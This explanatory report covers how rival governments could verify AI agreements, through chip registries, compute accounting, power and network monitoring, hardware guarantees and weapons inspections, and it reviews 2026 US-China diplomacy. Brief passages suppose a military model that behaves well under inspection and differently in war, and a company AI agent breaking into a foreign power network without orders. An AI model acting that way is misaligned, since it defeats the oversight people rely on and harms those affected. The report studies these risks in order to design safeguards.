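A registry would record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip, and inspectors would visit a random sample to confirm that the chips were there. Aarne and Petrie would also register data centres, chip factories and the machines that make chips, so that a government could not easily produce chips in secret. Inspectors would learn nothing about what the chips were calculating. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

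No international chip registry exists, and one would have to include chips that companies have already sold. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped half a million H100 chips in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. Aarne and Petrie think a census could find most such chips, because a few multinational companies own the majority and have to keep export records. But a government could make companies falsify those records. A census that missed 2% of two million chips would leave 40,000 unaccounted for.

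Export controls give governments a chance to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reviews ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. One established method compares a buyer's declared use with its line of business. A newer idea is to audit how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. Timing a chip's replies to signals from a trusted landmark could also help prove its location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres of the landmark. These methods can reveal violations, but enforcing the controls requires further action.

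Governments would also have to decide which chips to cover. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers only specialised AI chips and leaves consumer graphics cards to later research. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt those cards, even though the best are not much weaker than data-centre chips, because a state that bought tens of thousands of them would attract attention.

### How big is a secret training run?

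Suppose that a government wants to train a model with 10^26 operations. A chip that delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice, would complete this many in 100 days (8.64 million seconds):

4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 3.5 × 10^21

The government would therefore need about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the substation and large cooling units that a site of that size needs, and infrared sensors can detect its heat.

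By 2026 the same run was easier to hide because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips deliver roughly 10^15 useful operations per second for about 2 kilowatts each. The table also shows what would happen if better training methods cut the number of operations to a quarter and the government then divided the work among ten sites.

| Training run, lasting 100 days | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations on the older chips | 29,000 | 40 MW |
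| The same run on the newer chips | 12,000 | 23 MW |
| Newer chips and training methods four times as efficient | 2,900 | 6 MW |
| The same, divided among ten sites | 290 per site | 0.6 MW per site |
| 10^27 operations on the newer chips, at one site | 116,000 | 230 MW |

A data centre drawing 0.6 megawatts could pass for an ordinary factory. Splitting a training run among distant sites is usually less efficient, but in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately assumed that the loss would be small. They concluded that inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

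The last row shows why satellites are still useful. Developers of the most advanced models were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues, and a site that draws 230 megawatts is hard to disguise. Satellites are therefore more likely to reveal an attempt to overtake everyone else than an attempt to reproduce an older model. Aarne and Petrie consider this acceptable because whoever has the most computing power should also have the best defences. Their argument is less reassuring if the older model can already break into a rival's military networks.

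Inspectors on the ground could look for what satellites miss. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the design of nuclear plants during construction for hidden rooms and piping, and uses tamper-evident cameras, which show whether anyone has interfered with them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how such tools could carry over to AI. Baker and colleagues suggest using both design checks and tamper-evident cameras at data centres. But inspectors have to know where to go, and a government could build data centres underground or even underwater.

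National intelligence agencies can search without the other side's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. For AI, these agencies could look for unexplained buildings, front companies, or researchers whose habits suddenly change. Any of the builders and suppliers needed for a hidden data centre might also talk. But other countries can't easily check secret evidence. If Washington accused China of running a hidden data centre, Japan might have to take Washington's word for it.

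### Training runs

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. To check a declared training run, inspectors could use a method that researchers call proof of training:

1. The developer keeps a record of the data, code and settings, along with copies of the model saved during training.
2. It gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the record. The string reveals nothing about the contents, but it will no longer match if the developer changes them.
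3. Inspectors choose random segments of the run.
4. Computers that both governments trust repeat those segments and check that each produces the next saved copy, apart from small differences caused by the hardware.
5. Only a short result, such as pass or fail, leaves the building.

Harack and colleagues propose repeating the calculations in a neutral data centre that both governments had helped to build and secure. Neither government would see the other's models or secret tests. AI agents might eventually do some of the inspecting, and unlike human inspectors, they could have their memories wiped afterwards.

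Proof of training is still at the research stage. A developer that hasn't done the training might still invent a record that passes the spot checks, and researchers have no complete defence against this. Even a perfect proof would show only that the declared run took place, and the same data centre could have trained something else as well.

For that, inspectors need compute accounting, which compares the work that chips could have done with the work their owner declared. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, its declared work would keep them 70% busy, and power readings suggest they were 95% busy. The unexplained 25 percentage points are equivalent to 25,000 chips working full time. It is difficult to make these estimates precise enough. In a country with a million chips, an error of 3% could hide 30,000 of them, enough for the original run of 10^26 operations. With the newer chips, an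 error of 1.2% would be enough to hide the same run.

Recent experiments suggest that power readings can reveal more than a simple total. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a meter outside the chips could detect training hidden within declared inference (running a finished model to answer users). The method looks for synchronous training, in which chips work in step. In a long run, it caught most of the disguised training within a day, which is 1% of a 100-day run. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements of the current flowing into a real Nvidia H200 chip, including periods when researchers had hidden training in declared inference.

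These are promising prototypes, but a government would have strong reason to defeat them. It might train a model without keeping the chips in sync, or run useless calculations to smooth out the power use. Anything that slows the training would still give inspectors more time to find it.

Network taps offer a separate check. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, so taps on the cables could record a sample of the traffic for comparison with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design for a device that fingerprints and timestamps everything entering or leaving a cluster of chips. Inspectors could later ask the owner for the data and check that it matched the fingerprints. The design does not address hidden data centres. Taps that covered all the traffic between individual chips would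 require manufacturers to redesign some of their most closely guarded equipment.

Inspectors could also limit the network rather than monitor it, by dividing the chips into small sets with fast connections inside each set and slow ones between them. A company could still run models that fit inside one set, but it would struggle to train a very large one. Harack and colleagues cite work by Scher and Thiergart, who explored arrangements that would make forbidden training about 100 times as expensive. Inspectors would need to see only the wiring. However, slow connections would hamper permitted work too, and governments might have to rewire everything if smaller models became dangerous.

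Some AI chips already have useful security features. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing each other the data. Britain's AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. These features would give inspectors the most detailed view of a chip's work, but the chips might not withstand attack by the state that owns them. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. American inspectors would also have to trust security features designed by Huawei, and Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia's.

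Whistleblowers require much less engineering. Under the programme that Baker and colleagues describe, employees could see some of their company's declarations, meet inspectors regularly in person and earn rewards for reporting violations. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with contributing to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is

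1 − 0.99^287 = 94%.

With 20 carefully chosen people, it falls to 18%. A government would try to keep the group small and loyal, which will become easier as AI does more of the programming. Regulators could also require the AI systems doing this work to report violations, but a cheater might remove that behaviour.

If an agreement limits research as well as large training runs, people may be the best source of evidence, because a small experiment that leads to a better training method would hardly show up on a power meter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some of these methods are not ready to use, and some may turn out to be undesirable.

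### Deployed models

It is harder to check how governments and companies use a finished model. Inspectors could record a fingerprint of the approved model and require the operator to commit to a record of every request and answer. They would then rerun a random sample of the requests on a trusted computer. If the answers matched, that would show that the approved model produced the recorded ones.

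Sampling works well against widespread cheating. If inspectors checked one answer in 1,000, they would almost certainly catch an operator that had used a forbidden model for 10,000 of them. But if it had done so only 100 times, the chance would be

1 − 0.999^100 = 10%

and 100 answers might be enough to plan a cyber attack. The records would also contain private and military secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest letting armed forces delay inspection, though a violation could then go unnoticed for longer.

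Even a complete record may not show whether a user meant to repair a software flaw or exploit it. Inspectors also can't track every copy of a model. Anyone with an open-weight model can modify it by fine-tuning, a short period of extra training that needs relatively little computing power. Harack and colleagues consider fine-tuning nearly impossible to govern fully once copies have spread widely.

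Confidential computing can already produce a signed statement about which model gave an answer, and it is fast enough for everyday use. Mathematical proofs that don't rely on a chip's security are still much too slow. No one has yet combined these methods into a system that rival states would trust.

### Hardware that guarantees its own behaviour

Aarne and Petrie propose a more ambitious method, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would have a small "guarantee processor" that monitors its work, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. Governments could use flexHEGs for verification, where the owner could run anything but would have to provide signed evidence of what it had run. They could also use them for enforcement, where the chip would block forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size unless the model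 passed safety tests.

Enforcement would make it harder to leave an agreement suddenly. New rules would need digital signatures from all or most of the participating states, so no government could free its own chips from the existing rules overnight. It could still start making ordinary chips, but that would take time, during which the others could respond.

Rivals would have to trust the device. Each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the extra cost of security from about 5% to 10%. Inspectors would also oversee production and take apart a random sample. If they examined one device in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. The chance would be nearly 100% for the 12,000 needed in the training example,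 but only 0.1% for a single device, which might be enough to smuggle out a finished model.

The greatest danger is a flaw that only one government discovers. That government could remove the restrictions on its own chips while its rivals' chips stayed restricted, then refuse to sign any new rules. This could give it the decisive advantage the system was meant to prevent.

Aarne and Petrie also consider whether flexHEGs could reassure a state that is falling behind. A "balance of power" guarantee would keep rivals at a similar level, perhaps by limiting model size, sharing the best models or letting each side veto the other's largest training runs. A "sovereignty" guarantee would let the leader advance but commit it not to threaten other states' security, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

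The nuclear promise would be extremely hard to verify. Governments could limit some known threats without special chips, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile defences in 1972. To rule out unforeseen threats, inspectors would have to monitor a country's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie say this may be more feasible than it sounds if AI running on flexHEG devices eventually does most of the research, but it would still be very intrusive.

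The promise might fail even against a threat that everyone expects. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, so software that recognises missile trucks in satellite images could be small enough to train on unregistered chips. It would also be hard for a flexHEG device to identify what its calculations were for. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could easily detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone carried packages or bombs. At best, flexHEGs might show that a country had not secretly trained a very powerful model that could help find a rival's weapons, but they could not show that the country had no other way to find them.

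The value of such a promise to allies would depend on who made it. A believable Chinese promise would help preserve the American deterrent that protects Japan. If the United States made the promise, it would give up whatever credibility damage limitation had added to that deterrent.

The lagging state has reason to demand a balance of power guarantee early, because it might be too weak to insist on anything by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared. The leader would prefer a sovereignty guarantee, which lets it keep its lead.

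FlexHEGs are still an idea under development. Baker and colleagues report that research on them received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, with a further $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms more generally. Neither sum would pay for a new generation of chips that the United States and China would both trust.

### Drones and launch systems

Compute accounting reveals little about a drone's autonomy, because the owner may have trained its software on far fewer chips than any agreement would cover, and the software runs on the drone itself. Two drones can look identical even if only one needs a pilot's command to fire. Harack and colleagues examine four things a government might try to prove about such a weapon.

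| Claim | What inspectors would need | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot fire the weapon | The hardware design and access to individual drones | The owner rewires the drone, or an AI elsewhere sends the command |
| The drone is too weak for full autonomy | Details of its processor, memory and power supply | The owner fits a better computer |
| The drone carries approved software | A trustworthy fingerprint of the installed software | The owner installs an update after the inspection |
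| The drone followed the rules in use | Secure logs that inspectors can examine later | The logs are incomplete, or the violation has already done its damage |

Inspecting a weapon's hardware is technically possible today, but almost any detail of its design could help an enemy defeat it. Proving which software a drone carries would require devices and facilities that do not yet exist and would probably take several years to develop. Logs need no speculative technology. A drone could make a cryptographic commitment to its records during a war, and its owner could reveal them years later. But inspectors would see how the owner's forces operate, and a drone that flies for months might not have room to store everything.

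A nuclear launch system would be even harder to inspect. The Soviet Dead Hand system could have run automatically in the 1980s without advanced AI, so inspectors would have to trace every path from the sensors to the missiles, confirm that each one required a human decision, and test the system with false signals. They would have to do this again after every update. Inspectors who learned enough to vouch for the system would also know how to disable it.

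Governments might accept a simpler arrangement, in which a launch order had to pass through a physical switch that only a person on site could close. Inspectors could examine and seal the switch without reading any software. But they could not show that no other path bypassed the switch, or that the person would do more than follow the computer's advice.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts AI verification with inspections under the INF Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors distinguished the two by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No equivalent measurement can reveal in advance whether an AI model will behave harmfully. Researchers are trying to understand how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence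 that all experts would accept. A military model might also behave well during inspection and differently in a war.

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to work with arms-control specialists on these problems. One proposal is to monitor computing power only in military AI, which would leave commercial developers alone. They suspect that computing power is more closely linked to danger in military systems than in general-purpose ones, but they present this as a hypothesis to test. Inspectors would also have to distinguish military from civilian computing, although the same chips can do both.

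They acknowledge that the Biological Weapons Convention has never had a formal verification system, partly because so many governments and companies work in biology and most of their research also has peaceful uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify. This is a fair reason to doubt that better tools alone would persuade governments to let others inspect their weapons.

### How long would it take?

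Harack and colleagues judged whether states could verify several kinds of agreement in 2025 and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

By one estimate, engineers might design, build and install monitoring devices outside AI chips in as little as several months. A crash programme covering a few important data centres might take about a year, and a stronger system covering more chips would take one to three years. New features inside chips would take longer, because manufacturers would have to design new chips and sell enough of them to replace a meaningful share of the old ones.

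Baker and colleagues give no comparable timetable. They think governments could start whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly quickly, but that cheaters can probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reached a similar conclusion. It classed power monitoring, analysis of trade data and physical inspection as usable now. Proof of training, flexHEGs and meters inside chips that count operations still needed research, and the tools a treaty would need most were generally the least ready.

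The shorter estimates depend on political will that neither Washington nor Beijing has shown. They may also underestimate how long it takes to make a device secure against a hostile state. OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in December 2026, so designers will probably have to defend against AI attackers as well as human ones. AI could also help designers find flaws before the devices are installed, but each government would want to do its own testing.

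Governments would have to do much of this work before agreeing to limits. In Gan's example of a mutual pause, after about 19 months monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. If the countries paused first and then spent a year building the equipment, they would lack proper monitoring for most of those 19 months.

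## What restraint have governments accepted so far?

By December 2026 no treaty limited the AI that the United States, China or Russia could build or use in war. Governments lacked the equipment to verify such limits, so they had mostly made political pledges, which have no legal force and involve no inspections. They had also agreed to a few transparency steps, such as warning each other about serious accidents.

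### The treaties that lapsed or stalled

New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The two countries no longer have its routine for exchanging data and arguing about compliance, which would have been a useful start for talks on AI.

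President Trump wants "a new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits while its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but its members ended their 2026 review conference without an agreed final document. Negotiators also removed all language on AI from the draft (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, 2026). The conference works by consensus, so a few members can block a sentence that most would accept.

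### Pledges on nuclear launch

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made the broadest pledge about AI and nuclear weapons. In a joint paper for the previous review conference, they promised to keep human control and involvement in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. That November, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

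The Lima statement is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose that software mistakes a missile test for an attack and drafts three responses, and a president chooses one. The Lima statement allows this because a human made the decision. The 2022 pledge might not, because the software's false warning informed that decision. But the three governments did not define which actions are critical or how much human involvement is enough, so an officer's approval of the warning within ten seconds might be sufficient.

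Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, argues in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that keeping a "human in the loop" is necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone accountable. The nuclear powers have not held sustained discussions of how each applies the principle.

Congress wrote a version of the principle into its defence policy act for 2025, which made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The law is firmer than a diplomatic statement, but Congress can repeal it and it does not bind China.

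Russia has made no equivalent pledge about AI. Under its published nuclear doctrine, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, which implies a human decision in ordinary circumstances. The doctrine does not cover what happens if the president is dead or out of contact, the situation for which Soviet engineers built Dead Hand. Russia could therefore rely more heavily on automation without changing its doctrine.

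### Declarations on military AI

Other initiatives cover military AI more broadly. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the United States launched its own Political Declaration in 2023. The UN General Assembly has also passed non-binding resolutions.

| Text | Support | Positions of the major powers |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states | United States and China endorsed |
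| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | China and Russia did not endorse |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states | United States endorsed, China did not |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstentions | United States for, Russia against |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | About 115 for | United States and Russia against |
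| REAIM outcome document, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | United States and China did not sign |

States that endorse the American declaration promise to test military AI, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and make sure they can switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration sets no standard for the tests and leaves each government to judge its own compliance. An early version also included a promise to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage before other states endorsed the declaration.

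The REAIM documents have similar gaps. The 2026 text endorses legal compliance and sustained human involvement but does not specify what a person must do to be involved. Ariga (2026), in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, attributes the fall in signatures partly to a prisoner's dilemma in which governments fear accepting limits that their competitors reject. Some governments also hesitated because they were unsure of their future relations with Washington or Beijing. An ally that depends on American weapons might not want to sign principles that the United States had just declined to sign.

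Negotiators have made even less progress on autonomous weapons. States have discussed them since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but Ariga writes that the convention's expert group has not agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further talks. Russia voted against this resolution and another on military AI the same month. It generally argues that existing law is sufficient and that the subject belongs in the convention's meetings, where any state can block a decision.

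The 2025 resolution was the first on nuclear command. It is weak because most of the votes for it came from states without nuclear weapons, while the states that would have to change their practices were among its opponents. The United States has its own pledge and law in favor of human control over missile launches, so its vote against the resolution suggests that it prefers to set its own rules on how AI may support nuclear forces.

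### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026. After the first, in Beijing in May, China announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date for it. The United States had not issued a matching statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

At their September summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, with a session planned for November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, in which the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls them an "AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the name does not limit the talks to machines far more capable than people.

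The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the AI channel or what notice each side would owe the other.

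On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out an agenda for the dialogue. The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

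Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the agreement at one point as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and at another, more narrowly, as ruling out the launch of a "major military operation" without a human involved.

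A rule about any military decision would cover ship missile defences that fire automatically, which navies have long permitted, but a rule only about launching major operations would allow a commander to approve an invasion and then let autonomous drones choose every target. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement goes beyond the Lima statement by covering conventional war, but so far the public evidence for its terms is mainly one minister's television interview.

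Competition continued throughout, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent argued that rivalry would not affect the agreement on human involvement. This is plausible because a promise to keep a commander in charge does not require either country to slow its research.

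Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a "peace declaration" in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and did not commit to cutting their arsenals. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

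Even so, China's agreement to discuss nuclear risks with both countries is a change, since it has long resisted American efforts to draw it into formal nuclear talks. But a fuller version of *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the trip raised new questions among America's allies about Trump's closeness to Putin. An Estonian official, for example, might support everything the declaration says about nuclear risk and still worry about what else the three leaders discussed.

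### An accord with companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September, is an arrangement between the American government and businesses, not an international agreement. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes its contents as voluntary commitments in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

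Neither the Chinese nor the Russian government made any promises under the accord. The American government can put pressure on a company that ignores its commitments, as it did in June when it cut off Anthropic's foreign users. Its only such power over a developer in Beijing is to restrict the chips that the developer can buy. Safety teams and auditors inside companies also would not stop the Pentagon from using a finished model in a risky way.

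The accord could still help diplomacy indirectly. If auditors develop good tests for dangerous models, American officials will have something specific to offer in the dialogue with China. But a Chinese official would have little reason to accept an American auditor's verdict without seeing the evidence, which companies and intelligence agencies may want to keep secret.

Ariga suggests that America's allies in the Pax Silica supply-chain effort could influence these practices in a different way, by making testing, record-keeping and incident reports a condition of joint projects. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have some influence because they supply technology that American developers need. They would have much less influence over Russia, which gives Baltic governments reason to avoid any condition that delays weapons they need.

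### Learning from incidents at sea

A confidence-building measure makes states less likely to misread each other's actions, but doesn't limit their forces. The best model for AI is an agreement about warships. During the 1960s, American and Soviet crews harassed each other at sea by cutting across bows, practising attacks and aiming guns. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. A captain who saw a gun turn towards the ship had to guess whether the other crew was about to fire.

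In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted rules for how their navies behaved near each other. Ships had to stay well clear of each other and use agreed signals to announce their manoeuvres. Crews could no longer simulate attacks by pointing weapons, and each country gave several days' notice of exercises that endangered navigation. Naval officers met every year to review incidents. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or even set a minimum distance between them.

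Sean Lynn-Jones judged the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* in 1985. It worked partly because sailors on both sides disliked the danger and could see for themselves whether the other crew was complying. It was less useful when a government wanted a confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to sail through Soviet territorial waters.

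In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It would be harder to apply, because an autonomous boat, unlike a human captain, will give way after a misunderstanding only if its programmers prepared it for the situation. Governments would have to build the agreed rules into their software and test them against each other's signals. Observers could still check compliance at sea, because they could see whether a boat responded to a signal.

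**Hotlines** let leaders explain an event before the other side responds. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were flying to help the damaged ship *Liberty*, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an intervention. But a hotline works only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined an American call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The AI channel agreed in September will face the same problem in a crisis unless both governments appoint people authorised to speak.

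**Incident notification** is meant to stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of any nuclear accident that risked starting a war. A similar agreement on AI might cover an autonomous boat that strays into foreign waters, or a company's AI agent that breaks into a Chinese power network without orders.

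A calculation shows what such a message could achieve. Suppose that Chinese officials initially put the chance that an intrusion was deliberate at 20%. They expect the United States to report a real accident 90% of the time, and to claim that a deliberate attack was an accident 50% of the time. After a call, the chance of an attack falls to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 12%.

If no call comes, it rises to 56%. Silence would therefore alarm China more than a message would reassure it. And if China expected an attacker always to call, a message would not reassure it. The United States would also have to do something an attacker would not want to do, such as shut down similar systems or hand over the data needed to remove the intruder. Notification also works only if the government knows about the accident, so companies would have to report to Washington before it could warn Beijing.

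**Common test standards** address the fear that a rival's systems are unpredictable, or that the rival will blame a deliberate act on a malfunction. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a first step, although it concerns advanced models in general, not weapons. Governments can share safety methods without sharing designs. In the 1960s, American officials spoke publicly about the electronic locks on their nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt similar ones.

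American policy makes this measure less credible. Ariga notes that the Pentagon's 2026 strategy sets a 30-day deadline for fielding newly released models and accepts "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. Detailed test results might also show Chinese officials how to make an American system fail, so the two sides would probably have to share their testing procedures but not their scores.

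**Marking autonomous systems** would let a commander see whether a vehicle had people aboard and whether anyone was controlling it. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames, teams responded much more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crew, so mistaking one for the other could start a war. The legal status of these vehicles has also caused trouble. In December 2016, a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and returned it five days later, after protests.

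No agreement between the major powers requires them to mark vehicles as crewed or uncrewed. A state might resist because a visible label would show an attacker which vehicles it could destroy without killing anyone. A state might also falsely mark an empty boat as crewed to protect it. In peacetime, vehicles could reduce the first problem by identifying themselves by radio only when challenged. Ships in a war would have good reason to turn these signals off, so marking is mainly useful in the tense period before fighting starts.

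**Doctrine exchanges** would let officials explain what their AI may do without further orders. In RAND's wargame, China did not know how many losses of uncrewed systems its opponents would tolerate until it had gone too far, and in the CSIS experiment, players who knew less about an adversary's AI used more force. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The nuclear powers have met for years to discuss their doctrines, but Kimball finds no sustained discussion of human control. Officials can lie in such meetings, but repeated meetings give the other side statements to compare with what it sees in exercises.

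### Kimball's proposals and the problem for allies

Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to go well beyond these steps. In September, he proposed that they formally commit to effective human control of nuclear use, preferably in a binding agreement. Military officials would also report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check their practices. His proposals build on an appeal that Nobel laureates and technical experts issued from Rome in July.

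He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would prevent AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. One firebreak might stop targeting software from selecting a nuclear early-warning radar during a conventional war unless a senior officer intervened. Without it, commanders under pressure could approve such a target without understanding its importance. However, the software would need a list of the adversary's nuclear sites, which the adversary would not want to supply. If it did supply one, it might hide conventional weapons beside the listed sites.

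Kimball argues that the nuclear powers should also stop relying on prompt retaliation and agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Ending the reliance on prompt retaliation would give leaders more time to examine a doubtful warning. A sole-purpose policy, however, would weaken the American promise to its allies, which has never excluded a nuclear response to a conventional invasion. Biden favoured such a policy before becoming president, but several allies objected and his government did not adopt it. If Estonia could count only on conventional help against a conventional attack, it would need many more troops or drones to deter Russia as effectively. A pledge of human control would not weaken the American promise in this way, because a president who promises to make any decision to use nuclear weapons personally can still decide to use them to defend Estonia.

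### Restraint before the weapons exist

Shaw and colleagues argue for "anticipatory arms control", which means agreeing on restraint earlier, before a technology takes a form that armed forces depend on or that governments can no longer restrict. They think AI needs this because its most important effects may come through the systems it changes, and because AI companies make design choices long before diplomats understand them.

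Governments have previously banned weapons they had little immediate use for. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, and governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army relied on them. It is too late to do the same for AI that selects conventional targets, which American forces have used against Iran, but there is still time to do it for AI in nuclear launch decisions.

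In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI companies to Asilomar in Pacific Grove, California, where scientists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The organisers later published seven principles, including meaningful human control over the use of nuclear weapons and a duty for AI developers to help govern risks in advance. They plan a second conference for April 2027.

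Shaw and colleagues say that several leading AI companies and multiple states support continuing the process. A company could act on the principles without waiting for a treaty, for example by refusing to help design a nuclear warhead. But Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that many firms and investors do not yet see nuclear restraint as their responsibility. A government could also turn to a more willing supplier or build its own model, so a company's refusal would delay a determined military more than stop it.

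### Would only the honest side be bound?

A pledge without verification restrains only the governments that choose to keep it. The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst precedent. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the convention opened for signature in 1972 but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

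Dodge and Hochberg's worry about one-sided enforcement by American courts applies less to a political pledge, because no court can enforce one. American officials would still find it harder than their counterparts to break a pledge secretly, because they face Congress, journalists and employees who may object. So some imbalance remains, though less than under a treaty.

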